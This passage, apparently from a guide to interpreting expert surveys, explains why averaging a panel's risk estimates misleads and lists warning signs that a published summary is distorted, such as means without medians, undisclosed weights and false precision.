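The results range from 5.5% to 41.0%, although all of them use the same eight answers. Averaging the column would be a mistake, because the rows are answers to different questions and the organisers could change the average by adding another row. A fair headline would be "Half of the panel put the risk at 5% or less, and half put it at 10% or more." That sentence is accurate whichever weights the reader prefers, and it doesn't suggest that anyone believes the risk is 22.9%.

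### Signs that a published summary has gone wrong

- The headline figure is a mean, with no median or chart beside it. A few very high answers may be producing most of it.
- Hardly anyone gave an answer close to the headline figure.
- Leaving out one famous person would change the result by a third or more, and the article doesn't mention it.
- The article treats the number of experts as proof that they are right. Three hundred people who share their sources may be worth three or four independent ones.
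- Only a weighted result appears, or the organisers describe the weights as "credibility" without giving the formula.
- The figure has changed since the last edition, but none of the recorded positions have.
- Two opposing quotations get equal space, and nothing shows how many experts hold either view.
- People who answered "uncertain" or refused the question have disappeared from the percentages.
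- The result is more precise than the answers behind it. An average of 22.89% means little when most people answered in round numbers.
- The article gives the date of publication but not the date of the answers, which may be years older.
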